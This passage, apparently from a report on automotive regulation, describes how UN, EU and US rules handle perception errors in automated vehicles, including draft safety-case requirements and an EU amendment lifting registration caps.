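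Session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describe both texts as relying more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Carmakers should therefore expect to justify their own figures for missed and invented objects, so sample size and independence are central to approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the evidence the global text requires, including virtual, track and road tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

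In May, the group was still discussing what counts as a missed object. One expert proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user", and others questioned whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the question, although the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Advice on what evidence authorities should accept was also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) scheduled a restructured draft for September.

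In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to recitals reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on European law, the European Commission planned to lift a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, starting with automated valet parking. Such a limit also restricts how many cars can repeat the same perception error.

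The new UN rules do not cover driver assistance systems. If a carmaker fits one, European Union law applies the technical requirements of UN Regulation 171. A VLM could therefore be subject to different approval rules in a Level 2 car and a robotaxi, even if it makes the same errors in both.

The United States and China helped lead the work on the UN's global regulation on automated driving systems, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The regulation does not by itself bind carmakers in either country. Each country has to implement it through its own regulatory process, according to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA can meanwhile respond to perception errors through defect investigations like those into needless braking, but these usually begin after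 cars with the fault are on the road.
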